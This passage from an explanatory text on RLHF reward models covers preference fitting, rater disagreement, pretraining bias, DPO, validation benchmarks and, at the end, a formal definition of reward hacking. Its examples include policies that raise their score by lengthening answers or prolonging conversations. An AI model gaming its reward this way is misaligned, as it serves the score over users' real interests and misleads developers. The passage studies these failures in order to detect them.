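The gap between two scores measures how consistently people choose one answer over the other, not how much better that answer is. Correcting an obvious spelling mistake might win 95% of comparisons, for a gap of about 3, while correcting a dangerous dose that most raters overlook might win 55%, for a gap of 0.2. If a third of the raters in the flu example had clicked at random, the short accurate answer would have beaten the false one in 70% of comparisons instead of 80%, and the gap would have fallen from 1.39 to 0.85, though neither answer had changed. If an answer won every comparison, a larger gap would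 always fit a little better, so the final number would depend on when the developer stopped training or on a penalty for large scores.

Developers can also ask raters how strong their preference is and use the answers to train the reward model. Lambert writes that Meta's Llama 2 team subtracted a margin from the gap between the two responses' scores inside the loss, so that a strong preference required a larger gap. The Llama 3 team dropped the margin because it brought little improvement once they had more data.

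A more serious ambiguity concerns what the score responds to. Suppose that in every comparison the more accurate answer was also the longer one, and raters chose it 80% of the time. The fitted weights for accuracy and length then have to add up to 1.39, but any split between them fits the ratings equally well. The split matters when a short accurate answer is compared with a long inaccurate one. The accurate answer has an 80% chance of being chosen if all the weight is on accuracy, 20% if it is all on length, and 50% if it is divided equally. More ratings of the same kind would not show which split is right. Liu and colleagues make the general point that comparisons identify only those combinations of weights that change the score differences between the answers compared. A developer who wants the score to follow accuracy therefore has to include pairs in which the more accurate answer is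 the shorter one.

### Judging the decision or the result

The fit also depends on an assumption about how people choose. In the early work on games and simulated robots, raters compared short clips, and every step in a clip earned some reward. Researchers usually assumed that people prefer the clip with the greater total reward.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, think this is wrong. One of their examples compares two clips. In the first, a car speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, a car that was about to crash escapes with only a scrape. The first car has lost no reward yet and the second has lost a little, so the first clip has the higher total, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

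They propose that people choose by regret, which measures how far the behaviour fell short of the best available. When actions have predictable results,

regret = V(start) − [reward during the clip + V(end)]

where V is the best total that one could still achieve from that position. Suppose a van loses 1 point per step and starts five steps from its destination, so V(start) is −5. Two steps towards the destination cost 2 points and leave a V(end) of −3, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Two steps away also cost 2 points but leave a V(end) of −7, so the regret is 4. The two clips have the same total reward, but only one of them shows good driving. The rest of the Bradley–Terry formula stays as it was, with the difference in regret replacing the difference in total reward.

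Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game in which they could earn or lose money, then asked them to compare clips. They kept 1,812 choices from 50 people who had shown they understood the game. The average loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for the total-reward model and 0.57 for the regret model. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% for the choices people actually made. The regret model described these people better than the total-reward model did, but it left most of their behaviour unexplained.

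The regret model also avoids an ambiguity in the total-reward model, where the same choices can fit rewards with different best policies. Adding 2 points to every step of the delivery game makes each step earn 1 point instead of losing 1, so the best policy becomes driving around forever. People who choose between equally long clips by total reward would still make the same choices, because both totals rise by the same amount. Choices based on regret would change, because the best policy has changed.

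*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if people choose by regret but the developer assumes they choose by total reward, the fitted score estimates the optimal advantage instead of the reward. The optimal advantage is how much worse an action is than the best one available at that moment, so it is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one.

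The difference matters for a chatbot in a conversation. Suppose a user writes that they feel terrible and asks whether it's flu. A reply that asks about their breathing gives no advice, so it does little good by itself, but it may be the best next move. A rater who chooses by regret will favour it over a reply with mediocre advice. Its high score then reflects how good a move it was at that point in the conversation, not how much the reply itself helped.

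The two interpretations lead to the same calculations in the usual training, which treats each answer as complete in itself. *Direct Preference Optimization* also needs no change, since *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that the leading method of fine-tuning language models follows from either assumption. The interpretations lead to different results if a developer adds up scores over a whole conversation. True advantages would add up to zero at best, so a longer conversation would gain nothing extra. But people's choices between answers don't determine the zero point, so a fitted model might give every decent reply a score of 1. A policy that maximised the total would then gain by keeping the user talking. Knox and colleagues found a version of this problem in small grid games, where errors in the learned function could lead a policy to avoid finishing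 a task or to finish it too soon.

### Averaging over raters who differ

A reward model receives the prompt and the answer, but usually no information about who rated the answer, what they believed or which instructions they followed. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects ratings but isn't given to the reward model. They imagine an assistant that advises students on applying to university. Most of its users come from high-income families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US scheme for students from poorer families. For the other users, knowing about the grant may determine whether they can afford to go.

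Suppose that in this example 80% of the users value the answer with the grant at 4 and the one without it at 5, while the other 20% value them at 20 and 3. The average value is (0.8 × 4) + (0.2 × 20) = 7.2 with the grant and (0.8 × 5) + (0.2 × 3) = 4.6 without it. But users choose the answer without the grant 80% of the time, so it scores higher by log 4, or about 1.39.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that raters choose it over another answer, so the higher-scoring of two answers isn't always the one most raters prefer. The fit ranks answers this way because, as noted earlier, it matches each answer's total number of wins, so an answer with more wins must have a higher score.

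The Borda count can rank an answer first even when another answer has a higher average value and would beat every rival in a vote. Suppose raters compare three replies to someone who has flu. The detailed reply covers medicines, doses and warning signs. The brief one recommends rest, fluids and seeing a doctor if things get worse. The vague one says only "Get well soon!" Sixty per cent of the raters want detail, and the rest feel too ill to read a long list.

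| Reply | Value to 60% of raters | Value to 40% of raters | Average value | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 10 | 3 | 7.2 | 0.6 | 1.24 |
| Brief | 6 | 5 | 5.6 | 0.7 | 1.55 |
| Vague | 0 | 4 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0 |

The detailed reply beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its Borda count is 0.6. The brief reply wins only 40% of its comparisons with the detailed one, but everybody prefers it to the vague one, so its Borda count is (0.4 + 1) / 2 = 0.7. The brief reply therefore gets the highest score. The fitted model predicts that 58% of raters would choose the brief reply over the detailed one, but 60% actually choose the detailed one.

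If the developer had left out the vague reply, the detailed reply would have scored about 0.41 higher than the brief one. So the ranking of two answers can depend on which other answers raters saw. The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If those who want detail pretended to prefer "Get well soon!" to the brief reply, the brief reply's Borda count would drop to 0.4 and the detailed reply would come first.

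A better fitting method can't solve the problem in general. If the poorer students valued the answer with the grant at 4 instead of 20, they would still prefer it to the other answer, which they value at 3, so every choice would stay the same. But the average value of the answer with the grant would fall to 4, below the other answer's average of 4.6. The same choices are therefore compatible with either answer having the higher average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only such comparisons can always recover the order of the averages.

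The score does rank answers by average value when the effect of hidden context is random in the same way for every answer, as when raters are just a bit careless. It isn't obvious that developers should always want the average. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that it gives the most weight to the people with the most extreme preferences, which could be dangerous. But a developer who reads the score as average benefit to users is assuming something the ratings can't support.

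Siththaranjan and colleagues' theorem also assumes that every answer can have its own score, which isn't true of a real reward model, so they tested the effect of hidden context on HH-RLHF, where some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They trained one reward model on each half of the data and one on both, then had them score pairs of answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4% of cases, the one trained on harmlessness in 3.7%, and the combined one in 25.1%. The combined model's scores followed neither concept, and you can't tell from a single score which of the two produced it.

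Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should estimate a range of values for each answer. The range will be wide if some ratings strongly favour an answer and others oppose it. Differences between answers accounted for 53% of the variation in estimated value on the combined data, compared with 89% for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone. The lower figure for the combined data showed that information was missing. Developers can also train on a value from the bottom of the range. In one version, this reduced the share of jailbreaks in which the harmful answer scored higher from 32.1% to 13.4%, without making the model worse at judging helpfulness. The reward model still had no information about which raters had followed which instructions.

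### What the pretrained model supplies

Ratings leave a lot about a reward model's scores undetermined. Much of the rest depends on the language model that the developer turned into the reward model.

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) examined reward models' scores without choosing the answers in advance. They had ten public reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" That meant about 128,000 answers for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2. The reward models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters, and all did well on RewardBench, a standard test.

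Their rankings differed widely, even among models from the same developer. One Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "love", along with "felicity" and "wonder". Near the bottom, it scored both "pathologist" and "blacks" at −9.25, almost as low as "killers" at −9.31. Across the models, Christian and colleagues found low scores for references to several groups of people, including Black people and Jews. They suggest that this may be a side effect of training for harmlessness. When raters reject hateful answers, they often reject answers that mention these groups, so a reward model can learn to penalise the mention instead of the hatred, much as it can learn to reward length instead of accuracy, but with worse consequences.

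The reward models also tended to overvalue common words, and their scores changed with the wording of the question in ways that resemble human framing effects. Presumably hardly any rater had judged "pathologist" as an answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. A score for such an answer is extrapolated from ratings of quite different answers, and the underlying language model influences the extrapolation.

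In the 2025 study, the choice of underlying model accounted for 27% of the variation in how much the reward models' token rankings differed. One developer had trained both a Gemma and a Llama model on the same ratings. The Gemma version gave its top scores to forms of "Love" and the Llama version to forms of "Freedom".

Christian, Thompson and colleagues investigated this difference in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (January 2026). They used a word list compiled by psychologists for two broad kinds of value. Agency covers individual achievement, with words such as "success" and "skills", and communion covers relationships, with words such as "friends" and "love". They then gave the same ten reward models 54 versions of the question, 27 about the greatest thing and 27 about the worst.

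When the question was what the greatest thing is, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. The effect was medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations) and also appeared among the top answers, which influence a policy most. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for Llama-based models.

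The language models showed the same difference before they became reward models. Llama gave relatively high probabilities to agency words and Gemma to communion words, in both the instruction-tuned versions and the versions that had only been pretrained.

To find out how much rating data it takes to remove the difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using identical ratings and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, the difference shrank quickly at first, stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training, and never disappeared. With a second dataset, they varied the amount of data from 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons. More data reduced the difference, and removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons.

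That figure doesn't reliably apply to other models. Christian and colleagues found that the gap between Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, and both Llama and Gemma remained after 100,000 comparisons. A pair of reward models from another team still differed strikingly after more than 630,000. That team used a training method designed to preserve the language model's ability to write, which may also have preserved its biases. All these results concern very short answers to one kind of question, so we can't infer from them that a Llama-based reward model would prefer self-reliant advice about flu.

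There is no correct answer to what the greatest thing ever is, so neither model was wrong. But a developer who collects ratings to learn what people value would want the score to depend on those people, and here part of it depended on whether the developer started with a model from Meta or Google. Developers who compare reward models built on several base models can at least see where the ratings didn't determine the score.

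The reward model also benefits from inheriting a pretrained model's features. Pretraining includes a lot of text about vaccines, so the model's internal features may already separate true claims about them from false ones. A few thousand ratings that favour accurate answers could then train the reward model to favour accuracy on subjects that no rater saw. Without pretraining, the ratings would provide very little information about answers outside the dataset.

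### Reward functions without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model, but a reward function is still involved. Rafailov and colleagues start from the usual aim of RLHF, which is to maximise the score minus the KL penalty, with β and π₀ as before. For any reward function r, the policy that does this best is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

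r(x, y) = β · log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] + β · log Z(x)

The last term is very hard to calculate, but it is the same for every answer to a prompt. Since the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between answers to the same prompt, the term cancels. The remaining term is an implicit reward, equal to β times the logarithm of how many times more likely the policy has become to give the answer. DPO puts this reward into the Bradley–Terry loss in place of a reward model's score and adjusts the policy so that its implicit rewards predict the raters' choices.

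Suppose β is 0.1 and raters choose the short accurate flu answer over the warm false one 80% of the time. The implicit rewards then have to differ by 1.39, so the logarithms have to differ by 13.9. The policy must make the accurate answer about a million times more likely relative to the false one. This can take only a small change per token, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the accurate answer has 100 tokens, raising the probability of each one by 15% is enough.

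The same arithmetic gives each token a share of the implicit reward. *From r to Q\** (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows that this share is any reward for the token itself plus the change the token makes to the expected value of what can follow. An early "cannot" in the flu answer might have a large share because it leads to a good ending. The paper also proves that, under mild assumptions, every language model is the best possible policy for some reward function, though possibly a very strange one.

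Calculating an implicit reward for a model doesn't show that anybody trained the model on it, or that the model aims at it. Christian and colleagues calculated one for the difference between Gemma and Llama, as though someone had produced Llama by training Gemma on rewards. Nobody had trained any of the Llama models they used from Gemma, so the implicit reward only described how the models differed. They gave more weight to tokens that at least one of the models was likely to produce. For the question about the greatest thing ever, the token with the highest implicit reward was "Freedom", and the lowest, apart from a formatting mark, was "Love". "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models that they tried.

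With DPO, the implicit reward is more closely connected to the ratings because training fitted it to them. It has the same ambiguities as an explicit score. It can rank answers by Borda count when raters differ, and it can fail to separate accuracy from length when the two always go together. A developer can also check it against new human choices by using it to score answers that weren't in the training data.

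## Validating a reward model against human judgements

A reward model can reproduce the ratings in its training data and still give wrong scores to answers that nobody rated. Developers check how often this happens by comparing its scores with new human choices between pairs of answers. The main measure is accuracy, the share of pairs in which the answer people chose also has the higher score. Developers often use accuracy to decide which reward model to train a policy on, but it does not reliably predict how good the trained policy will be.

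### Which pairs to test on

The cheapest test uses pairs from the original dataset that the developer kept out of training. But during RLHF the reward model scores only the policy's own answers to the training prompts, and these may differ a lot from the answers in the dataset. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, warn that accuracy on other material can mislead for this reason. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports a case where it did. When the researchers measured accuracy on a public benchmark instead of the training prompts, the more accurate reward models tended to produce the worse policies. (A second reward model stood in for the truth, so no person judged those policies.)

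A developer should take several hundred prompts of the kind that training will use, excluding any in the reward model's training data, and have the current policy write two answers to each. At least three raters should judge each pair, because with a single rating the developer can't tell whether the reward model made a mistake or the two answers were close in quality. Some raters should be people who didn't label the reward model's training data, since the InstructGPT reward models were about three percentage points less accurate at predicting the preferences of raters from outside their training groups.

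### Accuracy and its margin of error

In *DualEval*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a reward model to rank 18 language models, so they first checked it against people. Arena, which runs Chatbot Arena, had trained the reward model on more than five million human choices. In 74.2% of 376 pairs of answers to everyday questions, the reward model gave the higher score to the answer people chose.

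For an accuracy p measured on n pairs, the 95% interval is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here the square root is √(0.742 × 0.258 / 376), or 0.0226, so the interval extends 4.4 points either way, from about 70% to 79%. Halving the interval would take four times as many pairs, about 1,500. The formula assumes the pairs are independent. If the 376 pairs had come from only 50 prompts, or if one person had supplied a third of the choices, the real uncertainty would be larger.

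An interval this wide can still separate a strong reward model from a weak one. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a public reward model, scored only 59.6% on the same pairs. When Li and colleagues used each reward model to rank the 18 language models on everyday questions, the two rankings had a correlation of just 0.25.

The interval is too wide to separate reward models at 74% and 76%. A developer who tests both on the same pairs can learn more by looking only at the pairs where the models disagree. Suppose there are 40 of these, and one model is right on 24 and the other on 16. Forty coin tosses give a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time, so the developer has little reason to prefer the first model.

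Li and colleagues left out pairs that people had called a tie. This is reasonable, since a tie has no right answer to predict, but it means the 74.2% applies only to pairs with a clear winner. A policy's answers to the same prompt are often close in quality, and a reward model will probably do worse on such pairs.

### The ceiling that disagreement sets

Nobody can predict every rating when raters disagree. Suppose two raters agree on 73% of pairs, which is about the rate among the InstructGPT contractors, and suppose that all pairs are equally hard, so that the same share p of raters favours the more popular answer each time. Two raters agree when both choose the popular answer or both choose the other one:

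p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73, so p ≈ 0.84

A reward model that always predicted the majority would therefore match a single rater 84% of the time.

Real pairs vary in difficulty, which lowers the ceiling. In the most extreme case, all raters agree on 46% of pairs and split evenly on the other 54%. Two raters then agree 73% of the time (0.46 + 0.54 / 2), and a perfect predictor of the majority also matches a single rater only 73% of the time. The ceiling is therefore between 73% and 84%. The InstructGPT reward models matched raters in their training groups 72.4% of the time, so they may have been almost at the ceiling or more than ten points below it. We can't tell which from the agreement rate alone.

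Collecting several ratings per pair shows how agreement varies between pairs. If five people judge each pair, the developer can see whether most pairs split about four to one or whether some are unanimous and others split three to two.

The developer can also compare the scores with the choice made by a majority of raters. If 84% of raters favour the popular answer on every pair, the majority of three raters will choose it 93% of the time, and the majority of five 97%. An accuracy of 80% is then close to the maximum for single ratings (84%) but far below the maximum for majorities of five (97%). An accuracy figure therefore means little unless the developer also reports how many ratings each choice is based on.

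### Subgroups

The Arena reward model was right on 87.5% of maths pairs, 73.9% of coding pairs and 71.5% of pairs that needed other expert knowledge. The public model was right on 57.3% of coding pairs. With 195 pairs, that figure has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so the public model may have been hardly better than chance.

A reward model's accuracy can also vary with language. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on questions from ten cultures, each written in that culture's language. One model, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, picked the best of four answers 77.5% of the time in English but 64.3% in Vietnamese. Reward models generally did well on safety questions and worst on questions about values.

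A developer who wants a reward model to favour accurate answers should sort pairs by how the score might go wrong, as well as by language and subject. Useful groups include pairs where the accurate answer is shorter, where the false answer sounds more confident, and where the user has stated something false. A reward model that is right on 78% of all pairs but only 45% of those with a shorter accurate answer probably gives longer answers higher scores.

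A random sample may contain few such pairs. With only 30, the 95% interval is about 18 points either way, so the developer needs to collect more on purpose. If the developer checks 20 subgroups, about one will have a true accuracy outside its 95% interval by chance, so it is worth retesting a surprising result on new pairs.

### Agreement in ranking and in level

Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher. Some uses also require the score itself to be right, such as publishing every answer that scores above 0.5.

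*CogEvol* (2026) describes a family of models that generate slides and interactive web pages for lessons. Their grader combined AI judges, which marked a page's appearance and content, with an automatic check that the controls worked, rather than using a reward model fitted to ratings. To validate it, the team compared its scores with human ratings of 128 pages. The grader put the pages in roughly the same order as the human raters did, with a rank correlation of 0.749 (1 means the orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated). But it rated the pages far too generously, with an average score of 0.54, while the average human rating on the same scale was 0.25.

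Most of the gap arose because the human rater gave more scores at the bottom of the scale than the grader did. But the grader gave zero to 18 pages that didn't respond to the user, while the human rater gave 13 of them a little credit for what was on the screen. The team intended this disagreement, because partial credit would have rewarded the policy for producing broken pages.

A constant error in level doesn't harm training, but it would mislead anyone who took 0.54 to mean that people found the pages decent. A developer who needs the right level can use half the human ratings to map scores to ratings and the other half to check the mapping.

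The developer should also calculate the rank correlation separately for each prompt and model. The 128 pages came from eight prompts, with eight attempts at each from a small model and a large one. A grader that could only distinguish the large model's pages from the small model's might achieve a fair correlation across all 128 pages, but training depends on ranking one model's attempts at the same prompt.

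In an earlier version, the judges gave nearly every page high marks. One model's pages averaged 4.88 out of 5 for scientific correctness, and 91% got full marks. After the team rewrote the judges' instructions to describe what each mark meant, the average fell to 3.54, only 3% of pages got full marks, and the judges' rank correlation with people rose from 0.672 to 0.741. Subtracting a point from every mark would have lowered the average without changing the correlation, so the new instructions must have helped the judges tell pages apart.

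### What RewardBench 2 measures

Collecting human ratings for every candidate reward model is expensive, so developers often start from public benchmarks. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions that people had put to chatbots. In most of the benchmark, a reward model scores one good answer and three bad ones, and succeeds if it scores the good one highest. Guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The format is demanding, since a reward model with an independent 90% chance of ranking the good answer above each bad one puts it first only 73% of the time.

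| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the bad answers | How the team established this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | They contain false statements | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instructions | 160 | They break a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | A program checked the rule |
| Maths | 183 | The result is wrong | Models voted on the result, then people checked |
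| Safety | 450 | They comply with a request that a model should refuse | Written criteria and human checks |
| Focus | 495 | They drift off the question | The team altered the prompt to produce them |
| Ties | 102 | They are wrong, where many answers would be right | The team wrote and checked them |

The tie questions, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", have several right answers. Every right answer should score above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among right answers. The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so the 160 prompts with precise instructions count as much as a group as the 495 on focus.

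Most of these labels record whether an answer is correct or follows instructions, not which answer people prefer. Malik and colleagues chose such labels because preferences are subjective, but this makes the benchmark a poor substitute for comparing a reward model with human raters. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scores 78.4 on RewardBench 2, where guessing gives 25, yet it matched human choices on only 59.6% of everyday pairs, where guessing gives 50%.

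Malik and colleagues also tested whether the benchmark predicts how useful a reward model is. One use is best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. Across 113 reward models, each choosing among 16 answers, the correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87.

Each of 17 reward models was used to train the same starting policy, a version of Tülu 3 8B that had learned only from example answers. Before RLHF, this policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests of knowledge, maths, coding and similar skills.

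| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's average after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model family and prompts as the policy | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Same, but deliberately weak | 3 | 6.1 to 41.4 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Same family, ratings from other prompts | 2 | 65.8 to 67.1 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

In the first row, the benchmark scores differ by almost 19 points and the policies' results by 1.2. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.5, and the top scorer in the group produced a slightly worse one. The benchmark did identify the very bad reward models. But the three with the highest scores, which were also the best at choosing among 16 answers, hardly improved the policy. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with four other sets of benchmark scores. They advise developers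 to train their own reward model using a high scorer's recipe, starting from a model related to their policy, instead of using the high scorer itself.

The nine results don't establish that quality stops mattering once a reward model scores about 50. They are so close that chance differences between training runs could explain their order. They also measure skills such as maths, and two policies with equal maths scores could still differ in how accurately they answer a question about vaccines.

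*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which compared reward models of several sizes on the original RewardBench, also found the benchmark useful but not always predictive. The policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model improved its chat results mainly by writing longer answers, while the policy trained with a 72-billion-parameter reward model kept its answer length much more stable. The benchmark score mattered less than how easily a policy could exploit the reward model.

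### Why an accurate reward model can teach badly

Razin and colleagues give a mathematical reason why a reward model's accuracy isn't enough. Training makes a policy's higher-scoring answers more likely, so if all the answers to a prompt score nearly the same, they provide almost no training signal, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly.

They measure this with reward variance, the spread of the scores over the answers that the policy actually tends to write. For two answers y and y′ that the policy writes independently,

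reward variance = ½ × average of (score(y) − score(y′))²

Accuracy doesn't measure the size of these gaps. Suppose a policy answers the flu question correctly half the time and falsely half the time, and almost never writes gibberish.

| Answer | How often the policy writes it | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | About half the time | 1.00 | 1 |
| False | About half the time | 0.98 | −1 |
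| Gibberish | Almost never | −1.00 | 0 |

Reward model A is 100% accurate because it ranks all three answers correctly. B gets one pair in three wrong because it ranks gibberish above the false answer. But on the answers this policy writes, the variance of A's rewards is 0.0001 and the variance of B's is 1. Training with B will make the policy prefer the accurate answer much faster, and B's mistake hardly matters because the policy doesn't write gibberish. Stretching all of A's scores wouldn't help, because both reward models already use the whole scale from −1 to 1. Nearly all of A's range separates gibberish from the other two answers, a distinction the policy has already learned.

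A policy that wrote gibberish half the time and false answers the other half would have to be trained with A. The variance of A's rewards on that policy's outputs is about 0.98, while B would train the policy to write gibberish. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that a reward model that works well for one policy can train another slowly. This may partly explain why the Llama-based reward models did so badly with a Tülu policy, though Malik and colleagues didn't show that variance was the cause.

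Razin and colleagues also prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as

1 / (reward variance)^(1/3)

If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the score. It covers ordinary language models but assumes exact calculations that real training only approximates. The proofs that compare reward models use a simplified policy in which each answer has its own adjustable probability. Experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters support the theory. In some, a policy trained on an imperfect reward model with high variance did better than one trained on the true reward.

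Accuracy still matters, because low accuracy can send the policy in the wrong direction, whereas low variance slows it down. Variance is much easier to measure, since it needs no raters. The developer has the policy write several answers to each training prompt, for example eight, then scores them and measures the spread within each prompt. The spread will change as the policy does, so the measurement is worth repeating during training.

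### Measures that may predict training better

A reward model might also be accurate for the wrong reasons. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies generative reward models, which write an explanation before giving a verdict. In one example, a user's presentation went terribly. The reward model correctly prefers a kind reply to a clinical one, but the reason it gives is that the kind reply has a bulleted list. A policy trained on such verdicts may learn to write lists.

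The accuracy of two reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, differed by less than a point on each of three benchmarks. A policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved, while one trained with RRM-32B got much worse even as its reward rose. On one of the benchmarks, HelpSteer3, the explanation was wrong for 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

Lai and colleagues counted a reward model's verdict as fully correct only if its explanation matched a reference explanation. Across the reward models they tested, this stricter measure correlated with the quality of the trained policies at 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the benchmark, while ordinary accuracy correlated at 0.22 to 0.38.

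The contrast is less dramatic than it looks. The figures cover only seven reward models, and one of them, RRM-32B, had an unusually bad result. Without it, the correlation recalculated from the published HelpSteer3 figures is about 0.90 for the stricter measure and 0.81 for ordinary accuracy. Gemini-3-Pro, a Google model, both wrote the reference explanations and judged whether other explanations matched them, although for HelpSteer3 it worked from human reviewers' comments. A reward model's explanation also may not reflect what produced its verdict.

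Lai and colleagues found better evidence that explanations matter when they trained reward models to explain their verdicts correctly. With a 14-billion-parameter reward model trained this way, the policy averaged 61.7 on eight tests, compared with 59.4 when they had trained the reward model on verdicts alone. Most reward models output only a number, so they have no explanations to check. For these models, pairs of responses that separate accuracy from length or formatting serve a similar purpose.

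Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested a narrower concept in *Personalized RewardBench*. They wrote pairs of answers that were both good in general but differed in how well they met one user's particular needs. Human checkers rated the better-fitting answers about 4.9 out of 5 on the user's criteria and the others about 1.5, though both scored well above 4 for factual accuracy. The best reward model chose correctly 75.9% of the time in its strongest subject.

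The test predicted the results of training better than two earlier personal benchmarks did, but not well. Its rank correlation was 0.37 with those results and 0.26 with best-of-N results. A random ranking of the six reward models would reach a correlation of at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time. Ma and colleagues take the rankings to be sound because they measured each reward model's accuracy to within about 3 points, but that precision can't make up for having only six models.

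The cultural test has stronger support. Zhang and colleagues trained the same policy with 17 reward models, and scores on their test explained more than 60% of the variation in results. Scores on M-RewardBench, a translation of the original RewardBench, explained less than 10%. Those results came from other tests of cultural knowledge and appropriateness, so the comparison favoured a benchmark about culture. In practice, a test is likely to predict training well if it uses the concept, prompts and policy that the developer cares about. These differ between developers, so no public benchmark can match them all.

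Which reward model is best may depend on when training stops, so even a test with the right content can't settle the choice for every training length. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared an off-the-shelf reward model that reasons before its verdict with the same model after further training. The policy trained with the further-trained version reached a higher peak, 803 points on the study's reference scale of quality. But by step 460 it had fallen to 501, below the 542 of the policy trained with the off-the-shelf version.

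### Asking people about the trained policy

The most direct test is to train a policy on the score and ask people whether its answers have improved. The original and trained policies answer the same new prompts. Raters then choose which answer is better on the intended concept, without knowing which policy wrote it. If they choose the trained policy's answers 55% of the time, ruling out an even split takes about 400 comparisons.

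Having people rate a policy trained on the reward model requires a training run as well as the ratings, so researchers often replace the human raters. Malik and colleagues used tests with known answers, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o mark the open-ended answers, and Ma and colleagues used another language model, whose preferences agreed in direction with human ratings on 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs. There is therefore much more evidence about which measures predict test scores than about which predict people's opinions of a trained policy. A developer can get some evidence of those opinions from a short training run and a few hundred human comparisons, but should repeat the comparisons later in training, because longer training on the same score can undo an early improvement.

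### Mistakes that raters share

Suppose 60% of raters believe a flu jab can give you flu, and each rater prefers the answer that matches their belief. One reward model scores the accurate answer higher, and another scores the false answer higher. On this pair, the accurate reward model matches 40% of individual ratings and the other matches 60%. With a large enough panel, the majority will nearly always prefer the false answer, so the accurate reward model will look wrong when compared with the majority vote.

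If we trained a policy on each reward model and asked the same kind of people to compare the results, they would probably also prefer the policy trained on the wrong reward model. All these tests check whether the score matches the ratings without checking whether the ratings match the facts.

To test whether a reward model prefers correct answers, the developer needs pairs whose right answer is known from a source other than the raters, such as published evidence or a panel of physicians. The maths questions in RewardBench 2 provide such a test. Its factuality questions provide a weaker one because their labels rely on agreement between two language models, which can share a mistake just as raters can.

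Comparing the two kinds of test helps locate a fault. If the reward model matches the raters but fails on flu questions with known answers, the problem is in the ratings. If it fails on flu questions that the raters got right, the problem is in the reward model.

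## Training against the score and recognising reward hacking

Developers test a reward model on pairs of answers that were not selected for high scores. Training then moves the policy towards whatever scores highest, including kinds of answer that were rare in the test pairs. A reward model can therefore match people's choices well in testing and still lead the policy to worse answers.

### When a score can be hacked

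Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a true reward, which stands for what the developers want, with a proxy reward, which they train on. Let J be a policy's average reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

In other words, some change of policy raises the score and lowers the quality.

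Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no set of rooms scores higher than another set that is worth more to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer the other two. In this house, a developer can safely leave rooms out of the proxy only if together they are worth no more than each room that remains.

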